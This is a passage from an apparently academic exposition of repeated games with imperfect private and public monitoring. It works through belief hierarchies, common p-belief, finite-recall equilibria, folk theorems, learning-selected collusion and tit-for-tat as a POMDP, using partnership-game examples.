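Player 1's signal in round two depends on player 2's action in that round, so we now need to specify strategies to calculate beliefs. We assume both players use the copying strategy, cooperating after a good signal and defecting after a bad one. The beliefs are the same whether or not these strategies form an equilibrium.

Each player has 16 possible private histories after two rounds. Only four can occur if the player has followed the strategy, because his signals then determine his actions. GB means a good signal followed by a bad one. The table shows the probability that player 1 assigns to each of player 2's four histories, rounded to three decimals.

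| Player 1 saw | He saw GG | He saw GB | He saw BG | He saw BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GG** | 0.958 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| **GB** | 0.180 | 0.705 | 0.005 | 0.110 |
| **BG** | 0.257 | 0.015 | 0.672 | 0.057 |
| **BB** | 0.007 | 0.161 | 0.029 | 0.802 |

The second signal also changes player 1's beliefs about the first round, so she has to update her beliefs about both rounds together. After a good signal in round one, she assigned probability 0.028 to player 2 having seen a bad one. If her next signal is bad, that probability rises to 0.115, because a bad signal is more likely if player 2 has just defected, and he would have defected only after a bad signal.

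The game is symmetric, so the same table describes player 2's beliefs about player 1. A player 1 who saw BG and is about to cooperate assigns probability 0.928 to player 2 also being about to cooperate, which is the sum of the first and third entries in her row. Each row also shows what player 2 would believe after that history, so she can calculate what he expects of her by taking the same sum in all four rows and weighting the results by the entries in her own row. On average, she expects him to assign probability 0.877 to her cooperating.

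### Histories as types

The table alone was enough to compute the second-order belief. John Harsanyi's concept of a type, for which Mertens and Zamir later gave a general foundation, explains why. A type is a label for everything a player knows, and it comes with a belief about the other players' types. Since those types come with beliefs too, one belief per type is enough to generate the whole hierarchy. Type structures therefore represent players' hierarchies without requiring the analyst to specify an infinite sequence of beliefs (De Vito 2023, *Complete Conditional Type Structures*).

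In a repeated game, private histories are the types. Let $P(h_1,h_2)$ be the probability that the strategies and the signal table together produce the pair of histories $(h_1,h_2)$. Player 1's belief after $h_1$ is

$$\mu_1(h_2\mid h_1)=\frac{P(h_1,h_2)}{P(h_1)} .$$

This is the standard way to derive beliefs from a common prior, a single probability distribution from which all players start. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) uses the same form for types in general. Player 2's beliefs come from the same $P$, with $P(h_2)$ in the denominator, so $P$ determines every order of belief for both players. After two rounds of the copying strategy, $P$ consists of 16 probabilities.

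Hierarchies built this way are coherent, which De Vito defines as each belief agreeing with the one above it on everything they both cover. For example, when player 1 saw B, her second-order belief put probability 0.797 on "he saw B and gives 0.797 to my having seen B". If we ignore the part about his belief, we get her first-order belief, which put 0.797 on his having seen B.

Mertens, Sorin and Zamir construct a universal belief space, whose points specify the facts and every player's complete state of mind about them. They call beliefs consistent if a common prior could have produced them. The partnership game uses only a small part of this space, with two types per player after one round, four after two, and consistent beliefs throughout. Players in Harsanyi's games have their types from the start, whereas types here result from play, so a change of strategy alters $P$ and the belief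 that goes with each history.

In the other 12 histories, player 1 has departed from her own plan. These histories have probability zero under $P$, so the formula divides by zero there. De Vito studies this problem for sequential games in general and gives each type a separate belief for every event the player might observe, including events she thought impossible. In the partnership game, full support already fixes player 1's belief about player 2's history after each of these 12.

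Her higher-order beliefs are also still easy to calculate, although they now include beliefs of his that she knows are mistaken. Suppose she deviates from her plan by defecting in round one, and then sees B. She assigns probability 0.955 to his having seen B too. If he did, she knows that he is certain she cooperated and that he therefore assigns probability 0.797 to her having seen B.

### Whether players need the hierarchy

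To compare any two plans, player 1 needs to know how player 2 will act from now on. Under a given strategy, his private history determines this, so a probability for each of his histories is enough. If she saw B in round one and defects in round two, she expects to earn $0.203\times 0.634+0.797\times 0.434=0.475$ in that round. This calculation does not use the 0.641 found above. Later rounds work the same way, because his future actions depend on his present history and on signals whose probabilities she knows.

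The inequality that defines sequential rationality contains player 1's belief about player 2's private history, $\mu_1(h_2\mid h_1)$, but no belief about beliefs. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* likewise defines a player's continuation value as an average over the other players' private histories, weighted by the probability of those histories given her own history and the other players' strategies.

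Player 2's strategy must also be optimal for him. Checking this is a separate calculation that uses his first-order belief about player 1's history. Verifying a sequential equilibrium therefore requires two sets of first-order calculations, one per player. Higher-order beliefs are implied by the same numbers, but nobody has to compute them.

This depends on taking the strategies as given, as the definition of equilibrium does. If player 1 didn't know player 2's strategy, she would have to work out what he will do from what he wants and believes, and his beliefs about her would then affect her choice directly. Hierarchies of beliefs about strategies are central to work on which kinds of reasoning lead players to an equilibrium, and this is the use De Vito has in mind.

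The hierarchy can also become a problem when strategies use a summary of a player's history instead of the full history. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2020) studies players who receive private signals about a fixed unknown, such as the value of a product, and who see each other's actions. The paper looks for strategies that depend only on a player's current belief about the unknown and on public information. But if everyone acts on their beliefs, a player must estimate the others' beliefs to predict their actions. That estimate is private and affects what she does, so the others must estimate it in turn, apparently without end.

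They prove that the chain stops at the second step in their model. Once the unknown is fixed, the players' signals are independent, so a player's belief about the others' beliefs is a publicly known function of her own belief about the unknown. This argument doesn't apply to the partnership game, where actions are hidden and the partners' signals are correlated even when both actions are fixed, because both partners observe the same project's result. A player can still avoid the chain by keeping track of the partner's whole history, but she then has to consider many more possibilities.

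The main difficulty is the length of that list. Checking a pure strategy after ten rounds requires a belief at each of player 1's 1,048,576 private histories, and each belief assigns probabilities to the 1,024 histories that player 2 can have had if he kept to his strategy. This gives more than a billion probabilities for one player at one date. Each is easy to compute, but every further round multiplies their number by eight, and the game has no last round. Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty to inferences about the opponents' unobserved histories, which quickly become complicated even when the strategies are simple. If player 2's strategy has only a few automaton states, player 1 can replace the list with a probability for each state, which makes some of these games solvable.

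### From common knowledge to common belief

Nobody has to compute the hierarchy of beliefs, but it explains why players find it hard to coordinate. An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. When private signals have full support, neither player can rule out any signal the other may have received, so the only thing they commonly know about the signals is that some pair occurred.

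Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, provide a way to measure how far the players fall short of common knowledge. An event is common $p$-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least $p$, everyone gives a probability of at least $p$ to everyone doing so, and so on. Their main theorem, as Kajii and Morris (1997) restate it in *Common p-Belief*, reduces this infinite list of conditions to two. An event is $p$-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least $p$. An event $E$ is then common $p$-belief exactly when some $p$-evident event $F$ has happened, and everyone gives $E$ a probability of at least $p$ whenever $F$ happens.

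We again assume that both partners cooperated in one round of the partnership game. When both see G, each assigns probability 0.972 to this event, so by the theorem it is common 0.972-belief. When both see B, that event is common $p$-belief only for $p$ up to about 0.797. If cooperation required common 0.9-belief about when to stop, the partners could never stop together after a bad result.

This is consistent with the averages that fell towards 0.12. Common $p$-belief requires only that each belief reach a threshold, while an average also depends on how far beliefs fall below it in the less likely cases. When both partners saw B, player 1 assigns probability 0.797 to player 2 assigning probability 0.797 to her having seen B, and the same holds at every order. The average also includes the 0.203 chance that player 2 saw G, in which case he assigns only 0.028 to her having seen B.

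Common $p$-belief also clarifies Mailath and Morris's definition of almost-public monitoring. Their definition requires a player who receives a signal corresponding to a public signal to assign probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ to all the other players' signals corresponding to the same one. In Monderer and Samet's terms, whenever all players receive signals that correspond to a particular public signal, that fact is common $(1-\varepsilon)$-belief, given the actions.

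Small errors can have a much larger effect when the possible signals form a continuum. Kajii and Morris discuss an example in which two people each observe a number on a circle of length one, and the numbers differ by at most $\varepsilon$. A certain event is false whenever both numbers fall in a particular short stretch of the circle. Someone whose number is in the middle of the stretch is sure that the event is false. Someone a little further out may think the event is true, but thinks it too likely that the other person rejects it. For any $p$ above one half, each further order of belief widens the zone of rejection by $\varepsilon(2p-1)$ on each side, until it covers the circle. The event is therefore never common $p$-belief for small enough $\varepsilon$, although it is common knowledge whenever it is true if $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero.

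The partnership game has too few signals per round for this to happen, but errors accumulate over time. Suppose the partners cooperate for 25 rounds whatever they see, and player 1 sees only good signals. She assigns probability $0.9723^{25}$, just under one half, to player 2 having seen only good signals, so she thinks it more likely than not that their records differ. Players can remain more confident about facts that depend only on recent signals. After two rounds of the copying strategy, whenever both players have just seen G, it is common 0.928-belief that both are about to cooperate, even though two partners who both saw BG each assign probability only 0.672 to having identical records.

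### Continuing from a shared record

If the partners read the project's result in one shared report, the problem of beliefs about beliefs does not arise. Each report is common knowledge as soon as it appears, and so is the list of past reports. When strategies are pure and depend only on that list, each partner knows what the other will do next.

This is what makes repeated games with public signals tractable. Let $w$ be the state that the shared record has brought the players to, $\sigma(w,y)$ the next state after the report $y$, and $\varphi_1(w)$ player 1's payoff from state $w$ onward. Her payoff in the current round and all later ones, if the players now take the actions $a$, is

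$$g_1(a;w)=(1-\beta)\,u_1(a)+\beta\sum_{y}\rho(y\mid a)\,\varphi_1(\sigma(w,y)),$$

where $\rho(y\mid a)$ is the probability of the report. As Mailath and Morris explain, drawing on a 1990 paper by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, such strategies form an equilibrium exactly when the actions prescribed in every state $w$ are a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game with payoffs $g$. An infinite game thus reduces to a collection of one-round games, whose future payoffs are themselves equilibrium payoffs of the same repeated game. Economists call this property recursive structure.

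A shared report does not guarantee it, though. Players who randomize know their own past actions and can base later play on them. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, note that such private strategies bring back many of the complications of private monitoring, and can sometimes achieve more than any equilibrium in public strategies. The complications come from play that depends on private information, whatever its source.

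With private signals, the last term of the formula for $g_1$ is no longer correct. The players may move to different states after the same round, and player 1 doesn't know which state player 2 has reached. Her expected future payoff depends on her belief about player 2's state, and hence on her whole history. The players also enter every later round with correlated private information, which they did not have in the first round.

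Kandori observed that once some rounds have been played, the rest of an equilibrium under private monitoring is a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a recommended action for each player from a known joint distribution and shows each player only her own. Following the recommendation must be best for her, given what it reveals about the other players' recommendations. Under private monitoring, the private histories serve as the device, and the recommendations are plans for the remaining game. Under the copying strategy, the device draws one of four pairs of signals after one round, one of 16 pairs of histories after two, and one of more than a million after ten.

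The continuation of a Nash equilibrium therefore isn't a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game played from the start, so it doesn't meet the recursive method's requirement. The continuation is a correlated equilibrium, but allowing correlated equilibria doesn't restore the method by itself, because past play determines the correlation device and the analyst can't choose another.

Communication can create a shared record. Kandori notes that the folk theorem holds under private monitoring when players can communicate, but he also notes that antitrust law forbids communication in one of the main applications, collusion between firms.

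Kandori also finds a class of equilibria in which the correlation device stops growing. Suppose each player's strategy uses only her own last action and last signal. The current actions then determine the distribution of everything that follows, so one can write the players' total payoffs as a function of those actions alone. Kandori calls the one-round game with these payoffs a reduced game. He requires the players to play a correlated equilibrium of this game after every possible pair of last actions, with the last round's signals as the only correlation device. Older signals become irrelevant because each player's plan must be best even if she learns the other's history up to and including his last action.

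Sequential equilibrium requires less than this, even of one-round strategies. The player who saw BG under the copying strategy believes her partner will cooperate next with probability 0.928, which is an average over what he may have done in round two. The probability would be 0.946 if she knew that he had cooperated in that round and 0.921 if she knew that he had defected. Kandori's condition requires cooperation to be her best action in both cases, while sequential equilibrium requires it only at the average, which also depends on her signal from round one.

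## Public signals: strategies that use only the recent record

A strategy that uses only recent reports is much easier to test if the partners read one shared report instead of separate signals. Suppose the report on the joint project misstates the result with probability 0.025. The report is then good with probability 0.88 if both partners cooperate, 0.4525 if one does and 0.31 if neither does. Each partner's private signal was good with the same probabilities, so the expected payoffs don't change.

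### Why recent reports are enough

A public strategy depends only on past public signals and possibly the date, not on the player's own past actions. In a perfect public equilibrium, every player uses a public strategy, and after every possible list of signals the strategies from then on form a Nash equilibrium. Mailath and Morris call this the natural notion of sequential rationality for public strategies.

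Now suppose that player 2 uses only the last L reports and the date. Let $r$ be the list of those L reports, $f_t(r)$ his action at date $t$, and $ry$ the list after the next report $y$ comes in and the oldest one drops out. The most that player 1 can earn from date $t$ onward is

$$V_t(r)=\max_{a}\Big\{(1-\beta)\,u_1(a,f_t(r))+\beta\sum_{y}\rho(y\mid a,f_t(r))\,V_{t+1}(ry)\Big\}.$$

Neither older reports nor player 1's own past actions appear on the right-hand side, so an action that is best for her after one history is also best after every other history with the same date and the same last L reports. If she picks one such action for each date and each $r$, she has an L-recall strategy that does at least as well as any other strategy, including those with longer recall. If player 2's strategy doesn't depend on the date, hers doesn't need to either.

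We can therefore test an L-recall public strategy by comparing it only with other L-recall strategies. The comparison must still start from every list $r$, and it must let the deviator use the date if her opponent does. If her opponent behaves differently in odd and even rounds, for example, her best reply may depend on the date but not on any reports.

An L-recall profile that passes this test is also a sequential equilibrium. Player 1 may be unsure which actions player 2 took in the past, but his future actions depend only on reports that she has also seen. Her beliefs about his hidden actions therefore don't affect her choice, so any consistent beliefs support the equilibrium. This holds even after she has deviated from her own strategy.

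Doraszelski and Escobar (2011) make this point in *Restricted Feedback in Long Term Relationships* for any public summary of the past, such as a seller's rating. If everyone's strategy depends only on the current summary, it makes no difference whether players remember earlier ones, and some may remember more than others. *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, credits Press and Dyson with showing a related result in 2012, that a longer memory than the opponent's gives no advantage. The paper adds conditions under which a player can do just as well with a shorter memory.

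### Remembering one report or two

In the partnership game, the test for a one-report strategy involves two records. Take the copying strategy, so that both partners cooperate after a good report and defect after a bad one. Measure the value of a good report by

$$R=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\big[V(\text{good})-V(\text{bad})\big],$$

which puts future payoffs in the same units as a single round's payoff. Defecting on a cooperating partner gains 0.0935 at once and lowers the chance of a good report by 0.4275, so R must be at least 0.0935/0.4275 = 0.219 to deter it. With the copying strategy and β = 0.9116, R is only 0.201. One round of mutual defection is too mild a punishment, and the copying strategy becomes an equilibrium only when β reaches about 0.948.

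Two reports are enough at the original discount factor. The partners cooperate only if both of the last two reports were good, and they treat the missing reports at the start as good.

| Last two reports, older first | Both partners | Immediate effect of deviating | Later effect of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | Cooperate | +0.094 | −0.159 |
| Bad, good | Defect | −0.642 | +0.053 |
| Good, bad | Defect | −0.642 | +0.012 |
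| Bad, bad | Defect | −0.642 | +0.012 |

Deviating lowers a player's total payoff in every row, so the strategy is a perfect public equilibrium, and checking it took four comparisons.

Each partner expects 0.495 from this equilibrium. Grim trigger, in which one bad report ends cooperation for good, is also an equilibrium with public reports, but it gives only 0.481 because the punishment is longer than necessary. Both payoffs are fairly close to the upper limit for equilibria in which both partners always act alike. Even when both cooperate, 12 per cent of reports are bad, and each bad report must lower a player's later payoff by at least 0.219, so no such equilibrium can give more than 0.540 − 0.12 × 0.219 = 0.514.

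### When finite recall rules out cooperation

Limiting memory can shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs. In *Finite Memory and Imperfect Monitoring*, Cole and Kocherlakota (2005) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with public signals and considered only strongly symmetric equilibria, in which both players take the same action after every record. For some parameters, a long enough finite memory supports every payoff that infinite memory supports. For others, the only payoff that any finite memory supports is that of permanent defection, although infinite memory supports higher payoffs.

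With two signals, a short argument explains the collapse. The example is a different prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.25 and the cooperator gets −0.25. The report is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.7 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. With β = 0.9, grim trigger is an equilibrium and gives each player 0.526.

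A version with shorter memory would have the players defect if any of the last L reports was bad. They would cooperate after a record of L good reports and defect after a record of one bad report followed by L − 1 good ones. In the next round, the oldest report drops out of both records, leaving the same L − 1 good reports. A good report in the current round is therefore worth the same amount R after either record.

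Cooperation is best after the all-good record only if R is at least 1.25, since defecting raises a player's payoff by 0.25 and lowers the chance of a good report by 0.2. Defection is best after the other record only if R is at most 0.625, since cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff by 0.25 and raises the chance of a good report by 0.4. No value of R satisfies both. If players are willing to cooperate after the all-good record, each also wants to cooperate in the last round of punishment so that the punishment ends.

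This also rules out every other finite-recall rule. Whatever R is, only one action is consistent with both players acting alike, even if they may randomize. Two records that differ only in the oldest report must therefore lead to the same action, so a strategy with L-recall also has (L − 1)-recall. Repeating this step L times gives a strategy that ignores the reports. Defecting is always best against a partner who uses such a strategy.

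Grim trigger escapes the argument because an old bad report never drops out of its record. The partnership game escapes it because of its numbers. There, cooperation after a clean record requires R to be at least 0.219, and defection during a punishment requires R to be at most 0.642/0.1425, or about 4.5, which leaves plenty of room. In general, write $g$ for the one-round gain from defecting on a cooperator and $d$ for the resulting fall in the chance of a good report. Write $\ell$ for the one-round loss from cooperating with a defector and $e$ for the resulting rise in that chance. Finite recall can support cooperation in strongly symmetric equilibria only if

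$$\frac{g}{d}\le\frac{\ell}{e}.$$

A fixed-length punishment works only if players prefer not to end it early, so cooperating with a defector must either substantially lower a player's payoff or do little to improve the next report.

Doraszelski and Escobar find the same constraint in a general form. With unlimited memory, the future rewards attached to the next signal can depend on what happened before it, but with limited memory, one set of future rewards has to provide incentives after every current record. They apply this to a seller who meets a new customer each round and is tempted to supply low quality. Customers know only the latest signal about her performance. Above a certain discount factor, that one signal is enough to support every payoff that perfect public equilibria support with the full record. Below it, the only equilibrium repeats the one-round equilibrium forever.

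The collapse also depends heavily on strong symmetry. In the example, when R lies between 0.625 and 1.25, one player can cooperate while the other defects, and neither wants to change. Either player can be the defector, and an old report could decide which, so the step that removed the oldest report no longer works. Hörner and Olszewski (2009), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?*, call Cole and Kocherlakota's result an artefact of a further restriction and prove much more positive results for finite memory.

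### Cycles and announcement rounds

The same difficulty arises even when players see each other's actions perfectly, though not for the simplest patterns of play. To sustain mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with L-recall, the players can cooperate if the last L rounds were all mutual cooperation or all mutual defection, and defect otherwise. If one player deviates, exactly one of them cooperates in that round. Neither pattern produces this, so the players can detect the deviation from that round alone.

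Alternating patterns are harder. Mailath and Olszewski's *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* considers players who take turns defecting in the cycle CD, DC, CD, DC and so on, where CD means that player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. Suppose two further rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter a deviation, so the cycle should restart with CD after three rounds of DD in a row. A strategy with 3-recall may still fail to count these rounds correctly, as the following sequence shows.

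| Round | Prescribed | Played | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CD | DD (player 1 deviates) | CD, DC, DD |
| 2 | DD | CD (player 1 deviates again) | DC, DD, CD |
| 3 | DD | DC (player 2 deviates) | DD, CD, DC |
| 4 | CD | CD | CD, DC, CD |

After round 3, the last three rounds look the same as if the players had completed a punishment and then played the cycle for two rounds. The strategy depends only on those three rounds, so the cycle resumes.

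Player 2 has good reason to deviate in round 3. Player 1 defects in that round whatever she does. If she cooperates, the cycle continues, and if she defects, she gets three rounds of DD before the cycle restarts. She faces the same choice whenever DC is due on the cycle. The punishment is meant to make her cooperate there, and if it does, it also makes her cooperate in round 3. Player 1 can foresee this, so he prefers to cooperate in round 2, and the players would not carry out the threatened punishment.

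The records (DC, DD, CD) and (DD, DD, CD) differ only in their oldest round, but under the profile player 2 must defect after one and cooperate after the other. As in the collapse with noisy reports, both records lead to the same future, so the same choice must be best for her after both.

Mailath and Olszewski repair the cycle by letting play depend on the date. They divide the game into blocks of T rounds and reserve the last round of each block for an announcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players follow the cycle through the block and both cooperate in its last round, provided nobody has deviated. After a deviation, they defect for the rest of the block, including the last round. Play in the next block depends only on the announcement. The players restart the cycle if both cooperated in that last round, and otherwise they defect throughout the block.

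This strategy has T-recall because the announcement replaces everything that came before it. The punishment still lasts forever, since the players renew it in each announcement round. A single player can't end it, because restarting the cycle takes two cooperators and the other player will defect. The announcement rounds shift the average payoff away from the cycle's, but a long enough block makes the difference arbitrarily small. For patient players, the method can approximate any feasible payoff that gives everyone more than a strict Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

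### Folk theorems with finite recall

A full folk theorem also covers payoffs below the one-round equilibrium, down to the minmax, the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player. Punishing someone that severely may hurt the punishers, so they need a reason to do it. The usual solution is to design a separate punishment for each player. The others hold her to her minmax for a while, and then everyone moves to a pattern of play that treats her worse than it treats the players who punished her.

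With n players, the strategy must keep track of which of 2n + 1 situations the game is in: normal play, a minmax phase for each player, or the pattern that follows each minmax phase. For three or more players, Mailath and Olszewski use 2n + 1 announcement rounds, one for each situation, in which the players answer yes or no by their choice of action. If one player gives a false answer, the others' answers expose her and her punishment begins. A player who is already being minmaxed, however, faces no further punishment, so she takes whichever action gives her the highest payoff in that round, and the strategy relies on the other n − 1 players.

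The recall that the theorem requires depends on the target payoff and on how closely the players must approach it, but it doesn't grow as they become more patient. The incentives are also essentially strict, meaning that a deviation either lowers a player's payoff or changes neither her payoff nor future play. This strictness will matter once the signals become private. The strategies depend on the date, but the players can do without it if they have enough actions to make every deviation immediately recognizable.

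*Repeated Games with One-Period Memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) proves a folk theorem using strategies that recall only the previous round. It too assumes that players see each other's actions, and it requires action sets rich enough for a single action to encode the whole history. For example, a firm that sets prices could in principle record the past in the last few digits of its price. Two players who can only cooperate or defect can't encode the history this way, but Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian later proved a folk theorem for two-player games with finitely many actions, using a longer memory and a more complicated construction.

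Noisy public signals make announcements less reliable, because the other players may misread them. In *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* (2006), an earlier version of their paper, Hörner and Olszewski show that bounded memory can still achieve every perfect public equilibrium payoff above the minmax if there are more than two players, and above some Nash equilibrium payoff if there are two. They divide the game into blocks and follow each with a communication phase, in which the players' actions encode the payoffs they are to receive in the next block. According to Mailath and Olszewski, this construction requires longer recall as players become more patient, a public randomizing device, and exact indifference between several messages. That indifference makes the strategies depend on the precise signal probabilities.

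Hörner and Olszewski also assume full rank, which in its usual form requires the signals to distinguish statistically between a deviation by one player and a deviation by another. With two players and two actions each, this takes at least three signals. If the signal is only good or bad, and depends only on how many partners cooperated, players can't tell from it which partner defected. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the two-signal example of collapse, but it does show that finite memory doesn't always destroy cooperation when monitoring is imperfect.

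### Which equilibrium do learners reach?

Folk theorems establish which payoffs are possible in equilibrium, and these usually include the payoff from permanent defection. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study which outcome players reach if they have to learn each other's strategies, and how that outcome depends on the length of recall.

Each player in the model has a belief about how the others play after each possible sequence of the last L public signals, and plays a slightly randomized best reply to it. At the end of a long stretch of play, she may test the belief against what she has observed. She draws a new belief at random if the data contradict the old one. Even if they don't, she sometimes experiments by drawing a new one, with a small probability that falls as her expected payoff rises. As experiments and testing errors become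 rare, the players spend almost all their time at approximate perfect public equilibria that maximize the lowest expected payoff among them. This happens because the player with the lowest expected payoff is the most likely to experiment, so equilibria last longer when that payoff is higher.

Wang and Wu define equilibrium by testing only L-recall deviations, which is sufficient by the best-reply argument above. They prove that an extra round of recall never lowers the minimum payoff that learning selects, where payoffs are estimated using the players' beliefs. Any L-recall equilibrium is still an equilibrium with (L + 1)-recall, because ignoring the extra signal remains a best reply. The minimum may stay the same, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that longer recall helps.

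Their application is to firms that choose quantities and observe everyone's output with some noise. The firms produce low, collusive quantities unless one of the last few reports was far from both the collusive quantities and the competitive ones, in which case they produce the competitive quantities. If a firm deviates, whether during collusion or punishment, the report will probably be close to neither pattern. One report is therefore enough to reveal a deviation, as in the rule for sustaining mutual cooperation, and an ordinary punishment round doesn't set off another punishment. With enough patience, recall and accuracy, this is an equilibrium.

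Because such equilibria exist, learning with suitable parameters selects outcomes in which even the least profitable firm earns more than the competitive benchmark. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest they could earn by all producing the same quantity. Competitive play in every round remains an equilibrium, but the learning process rarely stays there. The process requires firms to know the game, start and end their testing periods together, and restart play from an empty record to collect data on the opening rounds. The number of possible records also grows exponentially with the length of recall, so long memories quickly become impractical.

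### Players who remember their own actions

The best-reply argument doesn't cover private strategies, which also depend on a player's own past actions. *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi, 2001) proves that in a game played twice, such strategies add no new equilibrium outcomes if every signal is always possible and nobody randomizes in the first round. Each player can then predict what the others did, and replacing each private strategy with a public one leaves the outcome unchanged.

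If a player randomizes, her actual choice becomes private information. In one of their examples, two players choose among three actions, with these payoffs.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r₁** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **r₂** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **r₃** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium gives each action probability 1/3 and each player an expected payoff of 1. If the players play the game twice and use public strategies, they must play this equilibrium in both rounds, for an expected total of 2 each. Now suppose they see a public signal after the first round, and each of its three values rules out three of the nine action pairs. One value rules out the diagonal, where both players get 0. A player 1 who chose r₁ then knows that player 2 chose s₂ or s₃, with equal probability. If player 2 repeats her action, player 1's best reply is to repeat r₁, which gives him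 1.5 on average. The other two values work similarly, so each player gets an expected total of 2.5 over the two rounds.

The signal is public, but what a player learns from it depends on her own action, so her best action depends on her beliefs about the other player's hidden choice. Better monitoring would make both players worse off, because if they could see each other's actions, they would have no private information to coordinate on and would again earn 2.

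Another of their examples uses beliefs to deter a deviation. Player 2 randomizes in the first round, and her second-round action depends on both her first choice and the signal. If player 1 follows his plan, her choice and the signal are independent, so her second-round action looks random to him. If he deviates, the signal becomes perfectly correlated with her choice, and the only combinations that occur are those that lead her to take the action that is bad for him. He gains 1 from the deviation and then loses 2. Player 2 never learns that she has punished anyone. The equilibrium survives small changes to the payoffs or to the signal probabilities, but almost never small changes to both.

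How one describes randomization also matters. *Equivalence of public mixed-strategies and private behavior strategies in games* (2002) shows that limiting players to public strategies is no restriction if they use mixed strategies, in which a player draws a complete plan at random before the game begins. She doesn't need to consult her past actions, because her plan and the public record together imply what they were. But her plan is private information, so the others still have to form beliefs about it.

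A private strategy with short recall can also respond to much older signals, because a player's last action can carry information about them. In the game where finite recall of the reports ruled out cooperation, suppose each player cooperates only if she cooperated in the last round and the last report was good. After one bad report both defect, and from then on each defects because she defected the round before. This produces the same outcome as grim trigger, with the same payoff of 0.526, but each player needs to remember only one round.

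This is a Nash equilibrium but not a sequential one. Suppose a player defects by mistake and the report is good anyway. Her strategy now requires her to defect forever, although her partner is still cooperating and she would do better to cooperate too. After other mistakes she should keep defecting, because an earlier bad report has already made him stop cooperating. She can't tell which case she is in from her own last action and the last report, so the short-memory strategy can't prescribe the best action in both.

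## Tit-for-tat with private signals

When reports are public, the best reply to a strategy that uses only recent reports also needs only recent reports. This is not true when signals are private, even if the partner uses a simple rule. Suppose player 2 uses the copying strategy, the private-signal version of tit-for-tat. His next action depends only on whether his last signal was good or bad, but player 1 didn't see that signal and has to estimate it.

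### Why old signals still matter

Player 1's own last signal helps her infer what player 2 saw, because both partners observe the same project. How much it helps depends on what player 2 did in that round. Suppose she cooperated and saw B. Player 2 saw G with probability 0.203 if he cooperated too, but only 0.045 if he defected, because failure was then more likely than success.

So she also needs an estimate of his last action. He based it on the signal he saw one round earlier, which she can't see either. To estimate that signal, she needs her own signal from the same round and an estimate of what he did then, and so on back to the first round.

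The table gives the probability that player 2 will cooperate next for the two extreme cases in which she is certain of his last action.

| Player 1's last round | If he defected | If he cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, saw G | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| Defected, saw G | 0.921 | 0.946 |
| Cooperated, saw B | 0.045 | 0.203 |
| Defected, saw B | 0.035 | 0.045 |

Her actual belief always lies between the two entries in the relevant row. So whatever happened earlier, it is between 0.921 and 0.972 after a good signal and between 0.035 and 0.203 after a bad one.

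Within those ranges, the exact probability depends on older signals. Suppose both players follow the copying strategy and start by cooperating. Player 1 assigns probability 0.185 to player 2 cooperating next if she has seen GGB, and 0.162 if she has seen BGB. The two histories differ only in the signal from three rounds ago.

The influence of old signals fades quickly. In a 2008 draft, Phelan and Skrzypacz note that Bayes' rule is a contraction when the partner uses tit-for-tat, meaning that two different beliefs always move closer together after the same observation. In the partnership game, a good signal shrinks the gap to about a twentieth of its size or less, while a bad signal can leave up to 72 per cent of it. But the gap never closes completely, so no fixed number of recent signals determines her belief exactly.

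### A decision problem with a hidden state

Player 1's search for a best reply is an example of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model in artificial intelligence of a single decision-maker who acts on a world she can't fully see. The world moves between several states with probabilities that depend on her action. She never observes the state itself, only a signal related to it. *How Is Cooperation/Collusion Sustained in Repeated Multimarket Contact with Observation Errors?* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2015) explains that in a repeated game, the hidden state is the current state of the opponent's automaton.

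For the copying strategy, there are two hidden states. Player 2 is in R if he is about to cooperate and in P if he is about to defect. Let $m$ be player 1's probability that he is in R, and let $B(m,a,y)$ be her new belief after she takes action $a$ and sees signal $y$. The most she can earn from now on is

$$W(m)=\max_a\Big\{(1-\beta)\big[m\,u_1(a,C)+(1-m)\,u_1(a,D)\big]+\beta\sum_y \Pr(y\mid m,a)\,W\big(B(m,a,y)\big)\Big\}.$$

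This equation has the same form as the one for public reports, except that her belief $m$ replaces the list of recent reports. The list had finitely many possible values and depended only on recent reports, whereas $m$ can take infinitely many values and each new belief depends on the previous one.

If player 2 uses a date-independent strategy with L-recall, his last L observations can serve as the hidden state, so the number of states is still finite. Player 1's best reply depends on her belief about those observations, which generally depends on her whole history. We therefore can't test an L-recall strategy by comparing it only with other L-recall strategies, as we could with public reports.

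Iwasaki and colleagues contrast this way of applying POMDPs to games, in which a player knows her opponent's strategy but can't see his actions, with the usual one, in which she sees his actions but doesn't know his strategy.

### When the chain breaks

The chain of estimates disappears when player 2's signal depends only on player 1's action and is independent of player 1's signal once the actions are fixed. The second condition is called conditional independence, and *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) focuses on private monitoring that satisfies it.

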